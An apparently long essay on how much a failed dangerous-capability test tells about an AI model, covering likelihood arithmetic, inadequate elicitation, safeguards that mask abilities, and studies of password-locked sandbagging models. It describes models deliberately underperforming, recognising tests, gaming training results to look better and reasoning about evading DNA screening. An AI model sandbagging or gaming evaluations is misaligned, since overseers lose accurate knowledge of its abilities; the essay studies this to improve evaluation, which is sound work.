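Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used public test called AdvBench. The probability of this result is about 59% if the model produces harm once in 1,000 requests and 77% if it does so half as often. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 and would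 lower that probability from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur compares a rate with half that rate, a demanding comparison, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. If the 1-in-1,000 rate were instead compared with a model that never produces harm, 520 clean answers would give a likelihood ratio of 0.59, which is stronger evidence but still weak. In either comparison, a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. Shifting the odds between a rate and its half by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

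Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, finding no harmful responses cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular biological or chemical danger is that rare, since nobody has good figures. Where one might be, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

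By the same arithmetic, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than a run with exactly one once the higher of the two rates exceeds about 0.13%. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean run carries about 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). Both results favor the lower rate in that case, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average and a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single harmful output counts against the model, yet is weaker evidence than a clean run, only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one reproduced success is far stronger evidence than a clean run.

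Kaur extends the analysis from fixed lists of prompts to any testing procedure. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure gets a harmful result from a dangerous model and *q*₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. A failure to get a harmful result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns divide them by less than eight. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate is a poor sign of a good test, since a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones.

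On the hospital network test, *q*₀ is practically zero because an incapable model will not guess the file's contents. The warning applies more to tests that an incapable model can pass, such as multiple-choice questions about pathogens, or written protocols that a lenient grader approves because they sound expert. How much a null result shows in the hospital test therefore depends on *q*₁, which cannot exceed *e* because a capable model succeeds only if the elicitation was adequate. Kaur would estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, but finds that laboratories almost never report one.

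Kaur also works out how strong a null result needs to be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. For the hospital network, this means *e* must be above 99%, however many attempts the testers make. It is hard to imagine a sceptic accepting so high a value for a few days of testing with one scaffold.

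### When a hundred attempts are not a hundred trials

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will usually handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

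Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The model gave an answer worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers per prompt, and on one of the four prompts the model gave bad answers in only about half of its samples. The report gives the share of prompts with a bad answer, which isn't enough to calculate the rate users would encounter, the share of all answers that were bad.

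Counting trials takes even more care when experts carry out the attacks. A hacker who tries a hundred approaches, each informed by the last, has run one trial, because one early misjudgement can spoil everything that follows. A second trial means starting again, with a different person or with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial. Barrett and colleagues, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument, similarly found its stealth tests less independent than their number suggested.

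Suppose a capable model succeeds in 10% of its attempts on half of all hospital networks and never succeeds on the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. If it makes one attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen networks, the chance that every attempt fails is about 0.6%. If it makes all hundred attempts on one randomly chosen network, that chance rises to about 50%, even though the average success rate and the number of attempts are the same, because half of the networks are ones the model can't break into.

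The 1 − *e* term in the earlier formula is the extreme case of such dependence. If the scaffold is broken, every run fails for the same reason. Sandbagging would have the same effect, since a model that recognises the test and deliberately fails would do so in every run.

### Presence and absence

Software engineers have a slogan for the sceptic's position. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that one can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that engineers cannot show such a device is correct while treating it as a black box, and have to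 reason from its internal structure.

People now apply the same idea to AI, as CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, does in a textbook chapter. Testing cannot prove that an ability is absent unless it covers every possible input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the slogan, points out this exception, but no one can test every prompt and scaffold. Testers can prove something narrower. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3%, for that model with that scaffold on that network.

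The slogan is wrong if it means that null results provide no evidence. The 50% estimate before the test must equal the average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by the probability of each result. At *e* = 0.9, the chance of a success is about 45%, and a success would raise the estimate to 100%. A failure must therefore lower it. The earlier calculation gives 9.5% after a failure, which is consistent because 0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 9.5% is about 50%. Anyone who would have counted a success as evidence for the ability must therefore count a failure as some evidence against it.

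Dijkstra's standard was also stricter than most decisions about AI require. He wanted the multiplier to be right every time, since nobody knows in advance which few multiplications it will have to do. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the probability of harm to be acceptably low, and a null result can help show that it is, even if it can't prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

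Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence of inability on its own. They accept that misuse testing could work in principle if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they think the testing of 2024 was extremely likely to fall short of that. They are more pessimistic about an AI system acting for itself, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit. This distinction is sensible because, for misuse, *e* depends on how the testers compare with other people, whose skill and money one can at least estimate, while for an autonomous system it depends on how they compare with the model itself.

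### When a sceptic may refuse to move

After a hundred failures, a sceptic may say, "If the model can do it, then your scaffold was the problem." This is often good reasoning, though it can sound like an excuse. At *e* = 0.9, the chance of a null result from a capable model is about 0.105, of which 0.1 comes from inadequate elicitation. So if the model is capable, the chance that the elicitation was inadequate is now 95%, up from 10% before the test. The sceptic is also right to care little about another hundred runs with the same scaffold.

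This is one reason the dispute persists. Suppose two people agree that *e* is 0.9, but one begins 90% sure that the model has the ability and the other 10% sure. After the same hundred failures, the first is at 49% and the second at about 1%. Both have correctly lowered their odds by the same factor. The first will now probably want better elicitation, while the second will want to release the model, and each can cite the same test.

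Refusing to update at all on a null result is harder to justify, because it makes sense only for someone who thinks the test had practically no chance of catching a capable model. A fair check is to ask for a prediction before the test runs. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model is capable and puts *e* at 0.3 should expect about a 15% chance of a success, and should drop to 41% confidence if none comes. If they call the test worthless only after the null result, there is good reason to suspect that they would have accepted a success as evidence.

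The most useful objections name a defect that someone can look for. If a sceptic says that the model kept failing because the scaffold garbled its commands, the transcripts should show garbled commands, and fixing the scaffold should improve the results. If neither is true, the sceptic has lost a reason for doubt. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Matthew Brewer defends a similar use of missing evidence in geology, where researchers often cite the absence of traces that they had no strong reason to expect. Brewer argues that such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect a theory to what they should find. A null result on the hospital network can be useful in the same way if it leads people to check the scaffold.

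A sceptic might instead reject every new test in advance without naming a defect. Suppose they start out 50% confident that the model has the ability, and give each test campaign a 30% chance of adequate elicitation. After ten independent campaigns with null results, their confidence should fall to about 3%. They can reasonably object that the campaigns weren't independent because all ten teams copied the same public scaffold, and anyone can check this. But if they stay at 50% regardless of who runs the tests or how, no result could count against their claim.

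Sandbagging is the hardest case, because a sandbagging model would be expected to fail every test it recognises. A sceptic can suspect it in good faith. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, concludes that behaviour alone can show that a model lacks an ability only if we assume the model is cooperating. The claim that a model is sandbagging remains testable if the sceptic will accept other kinds of evidence, such as fine-tuning results or an examination of the model's internal workings. If the sceptic rules those out too, the claim becomes untestable, though it might still be true.

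A developer who cannot settle the argument about *e* may be able to avoid relying on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument so that it rests mainly on safeguards meant to hold even if the model has the dangerous ability. It lists many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own, including the possibility that a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Most of these objections matter much less when the case rests mainly on safeguards, and the paper says there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether.

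## How tests have missed abilities that were there

People who doubt that a test was adequate are usually thinking of past tests that missed an ability. Some of these failures are well documented, either because someone later got a much higher score from the same model or because researchers had hidden the ability themselves and knew it was there.

### A security test that allowed no reasoning

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests gave the model a small C++ program with a memory flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models still had to improve and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state.

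Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning first. Human researchers make a guess, run the program, see what happens and try again. Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model work the same way by giving it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether a proposed solution worked. The model could make several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

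The top score on buffer overflows, where a program writes more data into a slot of memory than the slot can hold, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On harder tasks called advanced memory corruption, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. These gains reflect several changes, and the results for GPT-4 Turbo help separate their effects.

| GPT-4 Turbo's setup | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | The same, with an easy loophole removed |
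|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt and better crash detection, 1 attempt | not run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) | 0.32 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the Naptime scaffold. It raised the score on a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71, while twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. All the successes with Meta's prompt were partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected its scores to level off at around 0.50. A newer model would not have helped much without the scaffold. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not in Meta's study, scored 0.02 after twenty attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.99 with Naptime.

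The result on memory corruption is more mixed. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's own study, so the 0.24 in the headline comparison must belong to another model. A tool that made memory errors easier to detect doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score before the Naptime scaffold was added, and on a single attempt Naptime added only 0.04 to that. Its advantage appeared when the model had twenty attempts. Some of the programs also contained an unintended, easily triggered crash, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed it. Meta's test had therefore missed an ability, but part of the improvement came from a flaw in the tasks, to which a sceptic of positive results could fairly object.

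Glazunov and Brand did not think the models had become dangerous, and wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. The test always contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. Meta's scores were far too low, but its conclusion about the models of the time may well have been right.

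### Different testers and bigger budgets

Competent teams that were trying to measure ability have also got very different scores for the same model. RE-Bench, a test from the independent evaluator METR, gives models research engineering tasks from AI development. On one subset of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams was ten times the difference between the two models, so anyone who relied on Anthropic's figures alone would have underestimated both. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

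The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far tests can underestimate models' abilities when they set a small token budget. In its suite of narrow cybersecurity challenges, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of those. The newest models did even better with more than 100 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

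Success in these experiments rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount. If a doubling added 5 percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens (5.3 doublings) would add about 27 points and cost 40 times as much. Another 27 points would take 4 billion tokens per attempt. AISI warns that its samples are too small to pin down true success rates, and that the curves could shift with more data. But if the pattern holds, critics can always say that a tester stopped too early, and each longer test run to answer them will cost more than the last.

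Attackers can also easily use a larger token budget. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Newer models made a larger difference than bigger budgets did. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A developer assessing whether a gang could break into a hospital's network next year should therefore consider both bigger budgets and newer models.

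Evaluators can have a good reason to set a small token budget. When AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The cap lets AISI compare models, but failure under it would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

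The same conflict arises in tests unrelated to danger. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by placing a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the official setup for an ARC test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its view. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced only a sixth as much output, so a larger token budget alone would have been the wrong remedy.

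### Safeguards that interfere with the test

A tester can also fail to find an ability because the developer has blocked it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity or dangerous biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

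According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on the simulated hospital network would therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8. This would be a fair test of what a gang with a public account could do, provided it could not get around the classifiers, but would reveal little about what a government could do with stolen weights.

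At first Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI models differently. In the original text of the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness with methods such as changing the prompt or applying steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Users could learn from the system card that such limits existed, but could not tell when one applied to them.

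The researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that the hidden limits left outside testers unable to tell whether a model had failed a task or been blocked from doing it. Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could be higher for people who test whether a model can automate AI research, because the limits targeted requests like theirs. Testers can correct for a safeguard if they can see when it interferes, but they would have to guess how often a hidden one had done so. Running more attempts or reading the transcripts carefully would not necessarily help them find out.

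The policy lasted about a day. Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company had apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests about AI development now fall back visibly to an Opus model. Developers who use the model's programming interface get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

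Safeguards lower scores even when they are visible. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, again with identical weights, it listed both in the same table of results. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to hacking triggered cybersecurity safeguards. One remedy is to give testers a version without the safeguards. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, and could also read the model's raw reasoning.

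### Did safeguards hold back Fable 5 in Epoch's test?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test that seems open to Kapoor's objection. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

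GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch excluded out-of-scope improvements and accounted for the extra time its method took. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training).

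Owen and Bye do not mention Anthropic's safeguards when discussing these results, so they do not answer the objection directly. But the dates make it unlikely that the hidden limits were responsible. Anthropic announced on 10 June that it was making the limits visible. It suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export order and restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Using 3,000 GPU-hours in the three days before the suspension would have required more than 40 chips running continuously. Unless Epoch did that or had access before the release, at least most of the work must have happened after the limits became visible.

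The visible safeguards could still have interfered. Anthropic says its AI development classifiers target work such as systems for initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. Epoch's task was none of these, but the list is not exhaustive. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anyone with the logs should be able to tell whether Opus 4.8 took over some of the steps or the interface refused them.

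Other evidence suggests that the task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell far short, and Anthropic's classifiers could not have caused that. Epoch then gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not match the original result. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which appeared to have memorised the method, fell short as well. These extra runs make inability alone a good explanation for the low scores, but they do not rule out blocking, since a safeguard that hampered Fable 5's first attempt could also have hampered its second.

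### Models trained to fail

In all these cases, people had set up the test badly or restricted the model. Sandbagging is harder to catch because the model itself holds back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would notice it, using a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

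The red team made its two sandbaggers by training copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a much weaker 8-billion-parameter one. Each had a password that restored its full ability, so that the researchers could prove the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and its password was a string of reserved symbols at the start of the input. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was indenting the text that described its tools by two spaces instead of the usual four.

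The other three models were honest, but the red team had given them odd features to cause false alarms. The blue team could compare every model with a weak reference model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

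| Model | What the red team had done | Verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to sandbag on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Trained it to sandbag on hacking challenges | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
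| Yew | Padded a small model to look larger | False alarm | False alarm |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, both below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The rules may have exaggerated the team's confidence, since it could win only by giving each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

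Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model. In an easier practice game, where the red team had made little effort to hide anything, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers this way and raised no false alarms. Prompting did more harm than good in the main game. The team looked for prompts that produced suspicious jumps in performance, but some prompts also improved honest models, even when they had nothing to do with the task. Probes pointed to Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not consider them reliable enough.

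The blue team's most effective method was to train the suspect model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a test question. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that a single example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either sandbagger.

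Training is a flawed way to detect sandbagging because it also improves honest models. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Even Oak's 35-point gain would have been misleading, because its password restored only 13 points. The other 22 presumably came from something other than ending the sandbagging, and it is hard to tell whether training has revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

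In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer can find out whether a model could attack the hospital without deciding whether it was holding back. The developer can train the model on a correct example and then measure what it can do, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. A skilled hacker could write the example this method requires for the simulated network, but nobody can write one for an attack that no person or other model can carry out.

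Taylor and colleagues list several reasons for caution about the result. The contest involved only one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model. Password-locked abilities may also be easier to recover than those a model hides strategically. On the other hand, the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do it without reasoning about it. A model that planned its failures in its written reasoning might be easier to catch.

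### What models have done unprompted

Taylor and colleagues show that a model trained to sandbag can escape notice. The evidence that models sandbag without such training is much weaker. For its 2026 system card, Anthropic had another Claude model score 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 on AI research, biology and cybersecurity for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then read the nine that scored above a low threshold.

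In six of the nine transcripts, the model considered refusing and then made a proper effort. In one, it declined to use a trick that would have inflated its result. In the remaining two, from a task about getting DNA orders past the screening meant to catch dangerous sequences, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard to evade it. All eight transcripts that involved reluctance came from a helpful-only version, which is supposed to have no such hesitation. Anthropic doubts that the hesitation made the answers worse, and found no concerning sandbagging by the final model.

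This is the best evidence here of a model holding back on its own, but it is weak. The model's motive was an ordinary reluctance to do harm, which it stated openly. But the check would miss a model that, like Cedar, underperformed without writing anything suspicious. It also relied on one Claude model to screen another's transcripts.

To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise that someone is testing it, but recognising a test need not lead to a null result. In one of Anthropic's biology transcripts, the helpful-only model inferred from the question's format that it was probably in an automated evaluation, and treated this as part of its reason for helping. Recognition therefore raised its performance, if it had any effect. A sceptic of positive results could argue that the model would have refused a real criminal, but that hardly matters for an evaluation of ability, since testers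 remove refusals on purpose.

Models do not always write that they have recognised a test, so Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in Mythos 5's internal activity. Two of its methods often gave different results for which situations the model recognised as tests. When Anthropic suppressed one internal pattern linked to recognition, the model less often mentioned being tested and behaved worse, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This experiment is hard to interpret because some arbitrary changes to the model's internal activity affected bad behaviour about as much. It also measured the model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

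### How often do tests miss?

Nobody can calculate a general miss rate from these cases, because none of them comes from a random sample of evaluations. Project Zero picked a test that its researchers already thought was badly designed, and the red team was trying to win. A team that reruns a null result with a better scaffold and finds nothing new also has less to publish. The cases are a good reason not to assume that elicitation was adequate, but we can't tell from them whether the chance of adequate elicitation in a given test is 30% or 90%.

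Estimating how often tests miss abilities would require rerunning a random sample of past tests that found nothing, with much stronger elicitation. The first estimates would be rough. If 3 of 20 reruns turned positive, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. AISI's figure of 8% is the share of tasks in one suite that needed a large budget. It doesn't show how often tests lead to wrong decisions, because a single missed task can matter more than many others.

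Stronger elicitation has also made little difference to scores in some cases. With twenty attempts at the buffer overflow tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand found that small models struggled to combine the tools reliably. Part of the problem was that the prompt did not tell the model to look for a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to 0.72, and Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit too. On a single attempt at the memory corruption tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.26) than with Meta's prompt and the better crash detection (0.28).

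At the other extreme, a model may already score so high that a larger token budget would reveal nothing more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Larger budgets still helped on harder tests. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving on its simulated networks when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

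The elicitation gap therefore seems to be widest for models that are good enough to use the tools but have not yet mastered the tasks. If that is right, a developer can't assume that better scaffolds will make little difference to a new model because they made little difference to last year's. The old model may have been too weak to benefit from them, while the new one could get the same low score with the same poor setup but be capable of far more.

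## Whether the adequacy of elicitation can itself be shown

The strength of the evidence from a model's hundred failures on the simulated hospital network depends mostly on *e*, the probability that the elicitation was adequate. Testers therefore need a way to check their elicitation. The obvious check, whether it brought out the ability, works only if they already know the model has that ability, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

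The circle is a problem only after a failure. If the model reports what the file contains, the elicitation was evidently good enough.

### The dispute over Weber's detectors

Physicists have faced the same circularity. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium cylinders that a passing wave should set vibrating. Six other experiments found no such waves.

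The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute as it happened. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that physicists could not settle it by asking whose detector worked. A working detector is one that gives the right result, but nobody knew what the right result was, because nobody knew whether there were waves to detect. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists escape it through negotiation, which their careers and interests influence.

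Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument by testing it on a known substitute signal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he recounts how Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, even when his critics used it. The critics also shared their data and programs, and they didn't find Weber's signal when they reanalysed their own data with his method. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences in data that were recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists rejected Weber's claim for good reasons, though they followed no formal rule. According to Nautilus, they had reached a consensus against it by 1975.

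Collins answers that calibration assumes the substitute signal resembles the real one, and a pulse is not a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a fair test, but he denies that this makes Weber's critics irrational. Franklin accepts that the case is unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that the substitute is uncontroversial in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to justify it when it isn't. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to find the critics more credible.

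A more general problem, named after the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, is that a hypothesis predicts a result only in combination with background assumptions. If the result does not appear, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. For example, the hypothesis "this model can break into the network" predicts a success only if the scaffold works, the prompt is suitable and a hundred attempts are enough. After a hundred failures, someone can keep believing the model has the ability by rejecting any one of those assumptions.

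### How much of this applies to AI

The Duhem–Quine point applies in full, because it is a matter of logic. But testers can check many of the background assumptions separately, and each check leaves a sceptic with fewer assumptions to blame for the result. For example, testers can read the logs to see whether the scaffold passed on the model's commands, and ask a human hacker to confirm that the fifth machine is reachable.

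The experimenter's regress applies only partly to capability evaluations. A developer can keep a model's weights and let another team run a better test later, whereas Weber's events were over by the time he reported them. Testers can also try their methods on models that certainly have the ability, while Weber's critics had no source of gravitational waves to test their detectors with.

Collins himself describes a case where the circle was easy to break. A scientist struggled to build a copy of a laser, but there was never any doubt whether it worked, because everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete. Retrieving a file of random characters is an equally clear sign of success. If a stronger model can retrieve the file with the same scaffold, nobody can blame the weaker model's failure on a fault in the simulation or the grading.

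A stronger model that succeeds is a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends. But its ability is easy to see, and people who doubt a null result often suspect that the tested model has an ability that stayed hidden. To check whether their methods can reveal a hidden ability, researchers need a model that they know has one, and the simplest way to get one is to hide the ability themselves.

### Hiding an ability behind a password

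*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the kind of password lock that Taylor and colleagues later used in their sandbagging contest. The locked models imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. On the coding tasks, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model answered like a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers could measure a model's full ability by supplying the password, and then see how much of that ability they could recover without the password.

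The experiments covered coding problems, competition mathematics, explaining the mistakes in a piece of code, and multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exam questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The models never fully recovered their ability to explain mistakes in code.

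Demonstrations on one subject also unlocked the model's ability in others, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. This suggests that fine-tuning did so well because the ability was intact and training only had to change when the model used it, which a few examples could do.

Poor demonstrations, taken from a weaker model, worked less well. The locked models overtook the weaker model but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

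Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones, recovered most of the coding ability, provided that the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. On mathematics, the models that imitated a 1-billion-parameter model produced too few correct answers to reward.

### Other locks and other techniques

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more techniques, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. It also introduced "circuit-broken" models, which had a lock that was meant to be harder to break. The researchers trained these models' internal activity, as well as their answers, to be different when the password was missing. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, the result showed that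 methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

A later study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this ranking is fragile. It tested several techniques on both kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without the password. "Base" models have had only their initial training, while "chat" models have also learned to follow instructions.

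| Technique | Password-locked base | Password-locked chat | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
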